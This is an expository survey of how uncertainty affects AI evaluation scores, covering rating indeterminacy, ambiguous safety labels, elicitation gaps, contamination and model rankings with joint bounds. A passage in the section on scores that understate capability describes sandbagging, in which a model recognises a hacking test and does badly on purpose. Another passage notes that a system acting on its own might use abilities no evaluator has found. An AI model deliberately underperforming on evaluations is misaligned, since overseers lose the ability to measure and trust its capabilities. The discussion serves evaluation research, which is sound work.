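Anahtarci also warns that labels chosen separately for each item may not match any coherent reading of the instructions. Suppose 60 of the 120 ambiguous chatbot answers are thorough but long, and the other 60 are brief but incomplete. A reader who values thoroughness accepts the first group and rejects the second, and one who values brevity does the reverse. Both give the chatbot a score of 76%. If these are the only two defensible readings, the range from 70% to 82% is much too wide, because its limits require rejecting both groups or accepting both, which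 neither reader does.

### Forced choices hide ambiguity

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how ambiguity affects the way graders are checked. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items where a rater could consider several ratings correct. Evaluators usually check a model grader against human ratings, but most rating forms allow only one choice, so a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable has to pick one.

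If 60% of raters choose "yes" and 40% choose "no", the share who find "yes" acceptable could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because some or all of those who chose "no" might have accepted "yes" as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices are not enough to determine this share, even when raters never make mistakes. The rating form needs to offer a "both" option or let raters tick every answer they find reasonable.

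Questions with several defensible answers cause problems when people and models choose between those answers differently. Suppose a person and a model would both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment. If the person picks "not toxic" and the model picks "toxic", the evaluator records a disagreement, even though both would rate the same labels as reasonable.

The earlier version illustrates the effect with a public collection of online comments whose available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say". Nobody knows how many of the raters in that group would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The table shows how often two of the five models they tested made the same decision as the raters.

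| Share of the "not toxic or hard to say" group who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the better grader if the unknown share is 20% or less, and Mistral Small is better at 30% or more. This share is a matter of fact, unlike the meaning of "toxic", and a better form would have recorded it. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, Guerdan and colleagues found that making raters pick one answer could lead evaluators to select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one they would have selected if raters could tick several.

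### When "ambiguous" is a score of one half

Safety benchmarks often include a middle category. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. On several benchmarks, a model acting as judge scored each response 0 if harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if safe. The usual safety score is the average. The table shows results for four of the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Each range runs from the score with every ambiguous response counted as harmful to the score with every ambiguous response counted as safe.

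| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 | 77% to 87% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.56 | 13% to 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3% | 92% | 5% | 0.51 | 5% to 97% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 36% | 44% | 20% | 0.42 | 20% to 64% |

The DeepSeek model looks worse than SmolLM2 if ambiguous responses count as harmful, and far better if they count as safe. Shaik and colleagues ranked 16 of the models under several rules for counting ambiguous responses. On HarmBench, where 55% of the labels were ambiguous, a model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart on average. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short, plainly unsafe requests, 6% of the labels were ambiguous and the average gap was 0.75 places.

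For HarmBench, though, most of this width comes from a badly chosen estimand. The benchmark gives 0.5 to responses that neither comply with the request nor explicitly refuse it. Small models often produce irrelevant or nonsensical text, and Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common for harder prompts and less fluent responses. A nonsensical reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is neither a refusal nor harmful. A reader can therefore use the 3% as the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers, provided the judge is accurate, and the 5% as its rate of explicit refusals. Simple Safety Tests gives 0.5 to responses that may be unsafe but are not decisively so, and a range is the right way to report those.

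Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous responses separately, which would let readers choose the estimand they need. They also suggest multiplying the average score by the share of unambiguous responses, which is harder to defend. On SALAD-Bench, another of the benchmarks, this adjustment moved Google's Gemma 2-2B down 17 places, although only 4% of its responses were classed as harmful.

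## From a test score to a claim about capability

Suppose an evaluator has every outcome, a correct answer key and a grader that never errs. The score is then exactly right about the items on the test, but most people want to know how the model would do on other items of the same kind, or on the work people give it, which is its capability in use. These are three different estimands, and knowing the model's performance on the test items exactly can still leave a wide feasible set for its capability in use.

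In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list the assumptions needed to get from a test score to a claim about capability. The test items must be independent of the model, so it can't have been trained on them. They must also be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. Claims about capability need further assumptions, for example that the test covers the parts of the task that matter. Where the evidence for an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise narrowing the claim.

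Even the first estimand requires more records than most evaluators keep. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct past claims from 124 evaluations in a public collection for the Inspect software, but 110 lacked the necessary evidence. They could reconstruct AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through text it reads. The same recorded attacks on Gemini 2.0 gave a success rate of 20.8% by the published method, 14.1% over all runs and 66.7% in the worst group of tasks. These rates measure three different quantities, so their spread is not a feasible set for any one of them.

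### Other questions of the same kind

Keller and colleagues use "generalized accuracy" to mean accuracy on other questions of the same kind. Its margin of error can be wider than that of benchmark accuracy, by an amount that depends on where the model's mistakes come from. For example, two models might each average 50% on 200 questions. The first always gets the same 100 right, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50% and repeating the test adds no information. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 6.9 points, because it might get more or fewer of another 200 questions right. The second model has an even chance on every question. One run gives a margin of 6.9 points for both kinds of accuracy, and 25 runs reduce both margins to 1.4 points.

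NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on a given table problem were fairly consistent from run to run, but varied more on a given logic question. To tighten the estimate, an evaluator should therefore put more effort into writing new problems for the table task, while repeating questions helps more on the logic task.

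NIST's preferred method is a generalized linear mixed model. A simple one has the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *p* is the chance that a given language model answers a given question correctly, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Statisticians call it "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed unknowns and the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. Fitting it to many models' answers gives the spread of that curve, and averaging *p* over the whole curve gives generalized accuracy. For example, if difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, a model with an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty has a generalized accuracy of about 81%.

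On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave estimates similar to those from plain averages but with narrower intervals. Both the single estimate and the extra precision come from assumptions. In the simple version, the benchmark's questions must behave like random draws from the population, their difficulties must follow the chosen curve, and once we know ability and difficulty, one answer must not help predict another. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but analyzing a benchmark's questions can't show that they resemble the questions in the population that were never written.

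A question can also have many wordings, and most benchmarks use only one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write the score on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the model's average accuracy over all natural wordings of the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of the wording used, and εᵢ is random noise. If we add five points to θᵢ and subtract five from *s*, the scores stay the same, so the data do not identify θᵢ. Adding questions would help if the effects of wording were independent and averaged out, but the same people or software usually write all of a benchmark's questions in much the same style.

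Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each score on the original wording with the average score over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by as much as 15 points, and they saw no pattern in the direction. A reader who assumes the error is at most 15 points would turn a score of 70% into a feasible set from 55% to 85%. Testing several rewordings narrows the set if they resemble what real users would write.

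### Tasks that the test leaves out

The gap between a benchmark and real work is usually much larger than a change of wording. Suppose a benchmark represents 60% of the tasks that a company wants a model to do, and the model scores 90% on it. With *q* for its unknown accuracy on the other 40%, its accuracy on all the tasks is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × *q*,

which lies between 54% and 94%. The arithmetic is the same as for missing outcomes. The difference is that nobody has given the model these tasks at all, so there are no outputs to grade later and often no list of the tasks.

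| Assumption about the untested tasks | Feasible accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 54% to 94% |
| The model does no better on them than on the tested tasks | 54% to 90% |
| Its accuracy on them is within 20 points of the tested tasks | 82% to 94% |
| It does at least as well on them as on the tested tasks | 90% to 94% |
| It does equally well on them | 90% |

Anyone who quotes the 90% as the model's accuracy at the job assumes the last row, an example of what Manski calls wishful extrapolation. The other rows can be reasonable, depending on how the benchmark's builders chose their items. If they left out tasks that were long, messy or hard to grade, the second row is plausible. If they kept only items that earlier models had failed, everyday tasks may well be easier, and the fourth row fits better. Human intuition about difficulty is weak support for either row, since NIST found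 only a weak relationship between how hard GPQA-Diamond's question writers thought their questions were and how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

The third row requires evidence, beyond a shared label, that success on one kind of task carries over to another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using the results of 53 models. On some benchmarks, the models' ranking correlated more strongly with rankings on benchmarks for a *different* concept than on benchmarks for the same one. In some cases, a shared format mattered more to these correlations than a shared concept. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of success on another task that people also call reasoning.

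The best safeguard is to test the model on a small random sample of the untested 40%. If it completes 30 of 50 sampled tasks, *q* is about 60% and overall accuracy is 78%, plus or minus 5.4 points. Even without a sample, the company knows that overall accuracy exceeds 80% only if *q* exceeds 65%.

The 60% figure is usually a guess as well. If the benchmark might represent anything from 50% to 70% of the work, the feasible set grows to 45% to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark samples its part of the work in the right proportions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) drops this assumption by measuring mismatch with total variation distance, which is the share of the test that we would have to swap for other tasks to match the tasks in use. Accuracy on the test and accuracy in use cannot differ by more than this distance. If the distance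 is 40% and the model scores 90% on the test, its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The lower limit is 50% rather than 54% because the model could have passed all the swapped items.

### What a finite test can certify

Wu and colleagues ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. For a claim about average accuracy, a random sample of the tasks in use is enough. This holds for any model because the guarantee comes from the sampling.

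A model may have to work in many settings, such as hospitals, banks and schools. If the settings have no tasks in common, the evaluator needs a separate sample for each. If they overlap, one pool of test items can serve them all, with different weights. A task that is twice as common in hospitals as in the pool counts double in the hospital estimate. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

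(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ)/ε²,

where *m* is the number of settings, ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. *V* measures how far the most unusual setting differs from the best possible pool, and is zero if all the settings are alike. Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, adding another similar setting costs very little.

Random testing can support a claim of high average accuracy more easily than a claim that a model is *always* right. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose two numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million) and add them. If a model got a million random sums right, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in a million. Its average accuracy would be very high, but it could still get as many as 3.3 million of the possible sums wrong.

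Choosing the questions more cleverly does not justify the claim. Wu and colleagues compare a flawless model with one that fails only on a single block of consecutive inputs, whose location the evaluator doesn't know. If the block holds 270,000 of the 1.1 trillion sums, a test of a million questions will miss it at least three times in four. The second model can also be simple, since a very small circuit can produce this pattern of failures.

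A guarantee is possible when something links the tested inputs to the untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of functions that compute whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two such functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one would pass 20 random tests only about once in a million tries. Large language models seem to have no such link, since a change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

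### Whether the questions can separate good answers from lucky ones

Evaluators can still list the wrong ways of answering that worry them and check whether the test would expose each one. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an identifiability audit in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, and it doesn't require running any model. They want to measure whether a model changes its answer when, and only when, the relevant facts change.

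Luo and colleagues' test items are logic puzzles in which a statement is true, false or unknown given certain facts. Each puzzle has an original version, one with an edit that changes the right answer, and one with an edit that doesn't. The researchers wrote seven simple response policies. One behaves as it should, another never changes its first answer, and a third changes its answer after any edit. The other four fail in ways that depend on which letter stands for which answer or on how the evaluator extracts the answer.

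All seven policies give identical answers on the original questions, so a perfect score leaves the feasible set for "does this model respond properly to changes?" at {yes, no}. More questions of the same kind would not shrink it. Adding the answer-changing edits splits the policies into two groups, and adding the harmless edits splits them into three. To separate all seven, the evaluator also has to use two ways of reading the answer and all six ways of assigning the letters, which makes 36 observations per puzzle. But an evaluator who only wants to tell the good policy from the six bad ones needs just two well-chosen observations, one with each kind of edit.

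Luo and colleagues then tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the original questions was 0.620, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.600 to 0.642. The rate of fully correct responses to changes was 0.324. A response counted as fully correct only if the original question was also answered correctly, so accuracy on the original questions alone gave a feasible set from 0 to 0.620 for this second rate. The narrow confidence interval around 0.620 did not help locate the true value within that set.

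In an earlier round with 24 puzzles, the models mostly failed to update their answers when an edit changed the correct one. When they had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of harmless edits but found the new right answer after only 16.8% of answer-changing edits. The comparison is imperfect because the answer-changing edits replaced a fact, while the harmless ones added an unrelated fact. Current models may also do far better. The audit covers only the seven policies on its list, and a real model could fail in another way.

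Such lists are even harder to complete when the target is a skill. In a later version of their paper, Jo and Wilson used the same answers to estimate their seven models' social reasoning under two theories. Under the first, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. Under the second, a lack of knowledge about the world could also explain them, and the scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. The test data do not show which theory is right.

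### When a score understates capability

A model can also fail an item it can solve, because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can therefore set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the elicitation was inadequate.

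If a model solves 5% of the tasks on a test, the feasible set for what it could solve with better elicitation runs from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case where the true figure was at the top of that range. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of security flaw. Another team then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

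Other gaps are smaller but still large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also notes that the research organisation METR for this reason treats its "time horizons" (the length of task a model can complete) as lower bounds.

The most systematic evidence concerns the budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, scores kept rising well past the point where evaluators normally stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the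 budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it distorts some measures much more than others. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the best models, this length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget can hide progress.

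A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on capability. A score that has levelled off is more informative, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can come from the test's own rules, such as a limit on the number of turns. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. This is decent evidence that more tokens would not help, but weak evidence about whether better tools would.

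What a lower bound says about capability also depends on the test conditions. In one of the two main conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 times. A success in that condition shows what the model can do with a reliable checker. Hospitals and law firms often have no such checker, so the condition without feedback is the relevant one for them. Some earlier studies also found that longer attempts can reduce performance, so a score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at the best budget, but not necessarily at every larger budget.

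Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also lowers the score. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test for hacking ability and does badly on purpose. Training the model on examples of success might force it to show what it can do, but only where people have examples, and they have none for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

Evaluators have one way to argue for an upper limit on misuse by people, where what matters is how much an attacker could get out of the model rather than everything it could do. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If they can draw out at least as much as any attacker, their best result is an upper limit too. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this, and the argument fails if someone steals the model or its developer releases it for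 download. It also gives no limit for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator has found.

### When a score overstates capability

If a developer's training data include the test's questions and answers, the model can pass by remembering them. This contamination breaks the first condition that Freiesleben and Zezulka set. It normally raises the score, so the score is an upper limit on what the model would get on new questions of the same kind.

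OpenAI noticed the problem on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the company's audit. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of the original fixes, and Gemini gave the exact line numbers of one change.

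These findings prove exposure but do not measure how much it raised the scores. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including these 31, and would have failed all 31 without help from memory. Its score on unseen tasks of this kind would then be at most 369 out of 500, or 73.8%. The findings set no lower limit, because memory may also have helped, undetected, with the other 369.

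The 31 passes are also a poor measure of the model's ability, because these tasks have flawed tests or descriptions. If GPT-5.2 could have written working code anyway, and memory supplied only an arbitrary name that the tests required, then the passes correctly reflect its ability, and subtracting them would make the score a worse measure of it. The contaminated score is therefore an upper limit only for unseen tasks with the same grading flaws.

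The usual remedy is to keep the test data secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data their developers cannot see. Jo and Wilson suggest that rewording old questions also helps, since the model has presumably not seen the new versions, though it may still remember the answers.

### When both errors may be present

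When an old public benchmark is run on a small budget, contamination may raise the score and weak elicitation may lower it. The score is then neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's real capability, and without further assumptions the feasible set is 0 to 100%.

Limits on the size of each error bring the set back under control. If contamination added at most *c* points to a score *S*, and better elicitation would add at most *e*, capability lies between

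*S* − *c* and *S* + *e*.

A score of 70% with *c* = 10 and *e* = 20 gives a range of 60% to 90%. The lower limit is easier to defend than the upper one. Comparing old items with fresh ones of similar difficulty gives a reasonable estimate of *c*. Testing with larger budgets and better tools only gives a minimum for *e*, because someone may always find a better method.

It therefore makes sense to deal with contamination first. Suppose the model that scored 70% gets 62% on 400 new, secret tasks with the same budget. If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, contamination accounts for about 8 points. The evaluators then raise the budget tenfold, and the score on the new tasks climbs to 74% and is still rising. After allowing for sampling error, they can say with 95% confidence that the model can solve at least 70% of tasks like these. The original score was also 70%, but nobody could have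 known whether it overstated or understated the model's capability.

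## Comparing and ranking models

People often use evaluations to choose between models, so the difference between two scores can matter more than either score. Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their feasible sets overlap. The limits of each set are the best and worst cases for one model, but both models answered the same items and each item has one right answer, so any completion must apply to both models at once.

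### One answer key for both models

Suppose two models answer the same 500 yes-or-no questions, and up to 25 of the labels in the answer key may be wrong. Model A matches the key on 410 questions (82%) and model B on 400 (80%). Taken separately, A's accuracy lies between 77% and 87%, and B's between 75% and 85%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that A could be from 8 points behind B to 12 points ahead.

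Neither extreme is possible, because the models gave different answers to only 30 questions. A matched the key on 20 of these and B on 10. On the other 470 questions they gave the same answer, so a wrong label there changes both scores by the same amount. If all 20 labels that favour A are wrong, B is right on all 30 questions and leads by 6 points. If all 10 labels that favour B are wrong, A leads by 6 points.

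This joint set is narrower, but it still doesn't determine the ranking. Each wrong label among A's 20 takes one correct answer from A and gives one to B, so five wrong labels produce a tie and six put B ahead. Rechecking the 30 labels does determine the ranking. If they all prove correct, A is exactly 2 points ahead in every completion. Up to 25 of the other 470 labels may still be wrong, so the separate ranges are as wide as before and still overlap.

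| Wrong labels | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25, anywhere | 77% to 87% | 75% to 85% | −6 to +6 |
| Up to 25, none among the 30 disagreements | 77% to 87% | 75% to 85% | +2 |
| Up to 4, anywhere | 81.2% to 82.8% | 79.2% to 80.8% | +0.4 to +3.6 |

The recheck matters because wrong labels tend to be on questions where good models' answers differ from the key, and B's answers differ from it on all 20 of A's questions. If the 25 wrong labels were scattered at random, about one of those 20 questions would have a wrong label, and the chance of five or more would be below 1 in 300, so the recheck could be skipped.

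Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift*, prove a general rule for labelling from scratch. Let *S* be A's lead, in items, on those that evaluators have labelled so far, and *R* the number of disagreements they have not yet labelled. On a test of *n* items, A's lead in accuracy then lies between

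(*S* − *R*)/*n* and (*S* + *R*)/*n*.

They used an extension of this rule to test classifiers that compare items using quantum states against 115 ordinary classifiers, on batches of 500 items. They needed between 0 and 33 labels, with a median of 13, to show that the quantum classifier was at most 1 point more accurate than the best ordinary one. When they chose which items to label without using the predictions, the median was about 246.

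The same reasoning helps with missing outcomes. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) compares an algorithm that picks patients for a care programme with the existing policy, in which doctors combined the algorithm's risk score with their own knowledge of the patient. Outcomes were available only for patients the doctors had enrolled, but the two policies would turn away many of the same people, so the uncertainty about those people partly cancels in the comparison. In a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records, the joint interval showed that the algorithm alone would be right in a smaller share of its "no" decisions than the existing policy, for every group except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate intervals supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. Both results depend on an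 assumption about how far the doctors' unrecorded knowledge influenced their decisions.

An unknown cancels out of the difference between two models' scores only if both models share it. If a crash loses model A's output on one item, model B's result is unaffected. On a programming benchmark, two models that pass the same task have usually written different code, and a weak test may have accepted one correct program and one faulty one. In these cases, evaluators should calculate the limits on the difference from each model's separate limits. The lowest possible difference is A's lower limit minus B's upper limit, and the highest is A's upper limit minus B's lower limit.

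Contamination can leave a ranking almost unchanged or move a model many places. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But one model that the researchers had deliberately contaminated fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, when they reworded the questions.

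The distinction between joint and separate comparisons is also standard in work on imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives several bets on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected payoffs, 1.12 to 2.80 and 0.93 to 2.78, overlap almost completely, but the first bet has the higher expected payoff at every probability in the range.

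### Why F1 rankings need more labels

For accuracy, a question on which both models give the same answer adds the same amount to both scores. This is not true of the F1 score, which equals

2 × (positives found)/(actual positives + items flagged).

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* uses ten items to illustrate the problem. Two classifiers, X and Y, disagree on three of them. X flags all three as positive and Y flags none, and only one is truly positive. Both classifiers flag another three items and pass the remaining four. If we also know that four of the ten items are positive, the other three positives must be among the seven items on which the classifiers agree, but we don't know which three they are.

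| True positives among the three items both flagged | F1 of X | F1 of Y | Accuracy of X | Accuracy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/7 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 3/5 | 4/7 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 6/7 | 80% | 90% |

Y is always 10 points more accurate, but X has the higher F1 score in the first three rows and Y in the last. X flagged six items and Y only three, so the F1 denominator is 10 for X and 7 for Y. Each positive they both find therefore adds 2/10 to X's score and 2/7 to Y's. If two classifiers flag the same number of items, their denominators are equal, and the labels on the items they disagree on are enough to determine which has the higher F1 score.

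The paper compares joint and separate bounds on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each with a batch of 500 items. The pairs come from 36 combinations of data and classifier type, and the researchers reserved 28 of these combinations for the main test. For each pair, they revealed the labels of all the items on which the two classifiers disagreed, then checked whether they could choose one classifier and guarantee that its F1 score was at most 0.01 below the other's, whatever the remaining labels were. Joint bounds gave this guarantee for 79.46% of choices and separate bounds for 6.57%. On average, the joint bounds on the difference in F1 were 0.173 wide and the separate bounds 1.585, out of a possible 2. When the researchers also supplied the exact number of positives, joint bounds gave the guarantee for 89.48% of choices and separate bounds for 18.80%.

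For the remaining 20.54%, the evaluator has to label some of the items on which the classifiers agree. The table gives the average number of labels needed out of 500, using the paper's labelling order that requires the fewest labels. The second row uses one pair from each combination, the pair with the ordinary classifier that did best on validation data.

| Pairs | Disagreements | Total for the exact F1 ranking | Total for a choice within 0.01 |
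|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,200 | 54.5 | 121.2 | 74.6 |
| One per combination | 30.7 | 92.6 | 40.3 |

The average number of labels needed for a choice within 0.01 ranged from 14 to 188 across the 36 combinations.

The guarantee applies only to two fixed classifiers with yes-or-no outputs on the batch of items tested, and it assumes that every revealed label is correct. An evaluator who doubts the experts' labels would need wider bounds. The paper also notes that the extreme completions may be improbable, that all the data come from existing benchmarks, and that statistical methods can use fewer labels if the evaluator accepts more assumptions or some chance of error. It reports the number of labels needed to compare a single pair of models. Evaluators cannot add these numbers up to find how many labels they need to rank many models, because one label can serve several comparisons.

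### When to stop labelling

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calls a set of labels a certificate if it determines the winner whatever the unread labels are. To test for a certificate, the evaluator compares a model with each rival separately, setting every unread label to the value that most favours that rival and checking whether the model still wins. If the model beats every rival, labelling can stop. The test is valid for any reading order, even one influenced by earlier results.

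Suppose there were no answer key for comparing models A and B, and experts labelled the 30 disagreements one at a time. A is certain to win once it has been right on 16 of them, because B can then be right on at most 14. If A is right on 20 in total, the experts will need between 16 and 26 labels, depending on the order. Kuboyama makes the same distinction between the smallest certificate, which an evaluator can identify only with hindsight, and the effort needed to find one.

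Kuboyama studies classifiers that answer when they are confident and pass the other cases to someone else. He evaluates them with AUGRC, which penalises confident errors more heavily. Suppose two classifiers both answer "no" to two questions, but one is more confident about the first question and the other about the second. Their accuracy is the same whatever the right answers are. If exactly one answer is wrong, the classifier that was less confident about it does better on AUGRC. Labelling only the questions on which the classifiers disagree can't rank them here, because they give the same answer to both questions.

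In 108 comparisons of four or eight classifiers on nine data sets, the labels of examples on which the classifiers disagreed were enough to settle every choice based on accuracy but none based on AUGRC. The smallest set of labels that could settle a choice based on AUGRC averaged 56% to 57% of all the labels, and the best reading order that Kuboyama tried used about 80%. Allowing a shortfall of up to 0.005 in AUGRC reduced that 80% to about 70%. With the same reading order on six of the data sets, a test based on separate intervals needed 99% of the labels before it could stop, while the joint test needed 85%.

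Evaluators can partly predict how much labelling a comparison will need. Kuboyama used only the classifiers' answers and confidence to show that labelling 20% of the items could not settle 96 of the 108 comparisons, whichever items the evaluator chose. An evaluator who runs out of labels before the test succeeds can still choose the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall and report that shortfall. Like the F1 bounds, these guarantees apply to fixed models on a fixed set of items, not to retrained models or new data.

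### Leaderboards with unordered pairs

A leaderboard can leave two models unordered unless one leads the other in every completion. The resulting ranking never contradicts itself, because if A leads B and B leads C in every completion, then A also leads C in every completion. Statisticians call such a ranking a partial order.

Suppose that among four models, A to D, only three comparisons are certain: A beats C, A beats D and B beats D. Each model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models certain to beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it is certain to beat.

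| Model | Certain to beat | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | none | 2 to 4 |
| D | none | 3 to 4 |

The ranges are convenient, but they lose information. Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, publishes a unique rank for each model and a "rank spread" based on the models' separate confidence intervals. Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the table, the ranges of A and C both include second place, although A is certain to beat C. Grouping models into tiers has a similar drawback, because B can't be ordered relative to either A or C.

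Most research on uncertain rankings deals with sampling error rather than wrong labels. Comparing models on the same items helps there too, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) do in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. In the 500-question example, A's 2-point lead has a margin of error of 2.1 points if we compare the models question by question, and 4.9 points if we treat their scores as coming from separate tests. So after the recheck, A is certainly ahead on these 500 questions but may not be on others of the same kind.

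Sampling error alone leaves many pairs of models unordered. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) puts 13 of 173 models in the top tier on a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, and several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks studied. The paper also estimates that the winning score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, because choosing the highest score favours models that were lucky with the questions. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than this overestimate.

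In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) present a method for people who check a leaderboard repeatedly while an evaluation is still running. In a simulation, they checked six equally good models 200 times. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their method. They also tested the method on the 20 highest-scoring models on a large public leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, it could certify half of the pairs that differed on the full benchmark, but it could certify almost none halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

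These intervals do not account for errors in the answer key, which have moved some systems by as many as nine places in rankings. To account for both answer-key errors and sampling error, an evaluator can calculate the smallest lead one model could have over the other given the possible answer-key errors, subtract the margin of sampling error, and rank the two models only if the result is above zero.

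When models are compared by votes between pairs of answers, a complete ranking may not exist, because people may prefer A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found many groups of models with such circular results. Ranking by accuracy cannot produce a circle, since each model has a single true accuracy.

### One ranking or a good enough choice

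A list that leaves many pairs of models unordered may seem unhelpful to someone who has to pick one. Arena shows a single ranking with the uncertainty beside it, and Xu and colleagues recommend much the same. This is a reasonable default, since the raw ranking is usually the best guess available, but people who look only at the ranking will treat a lead of half a point as a real difference.

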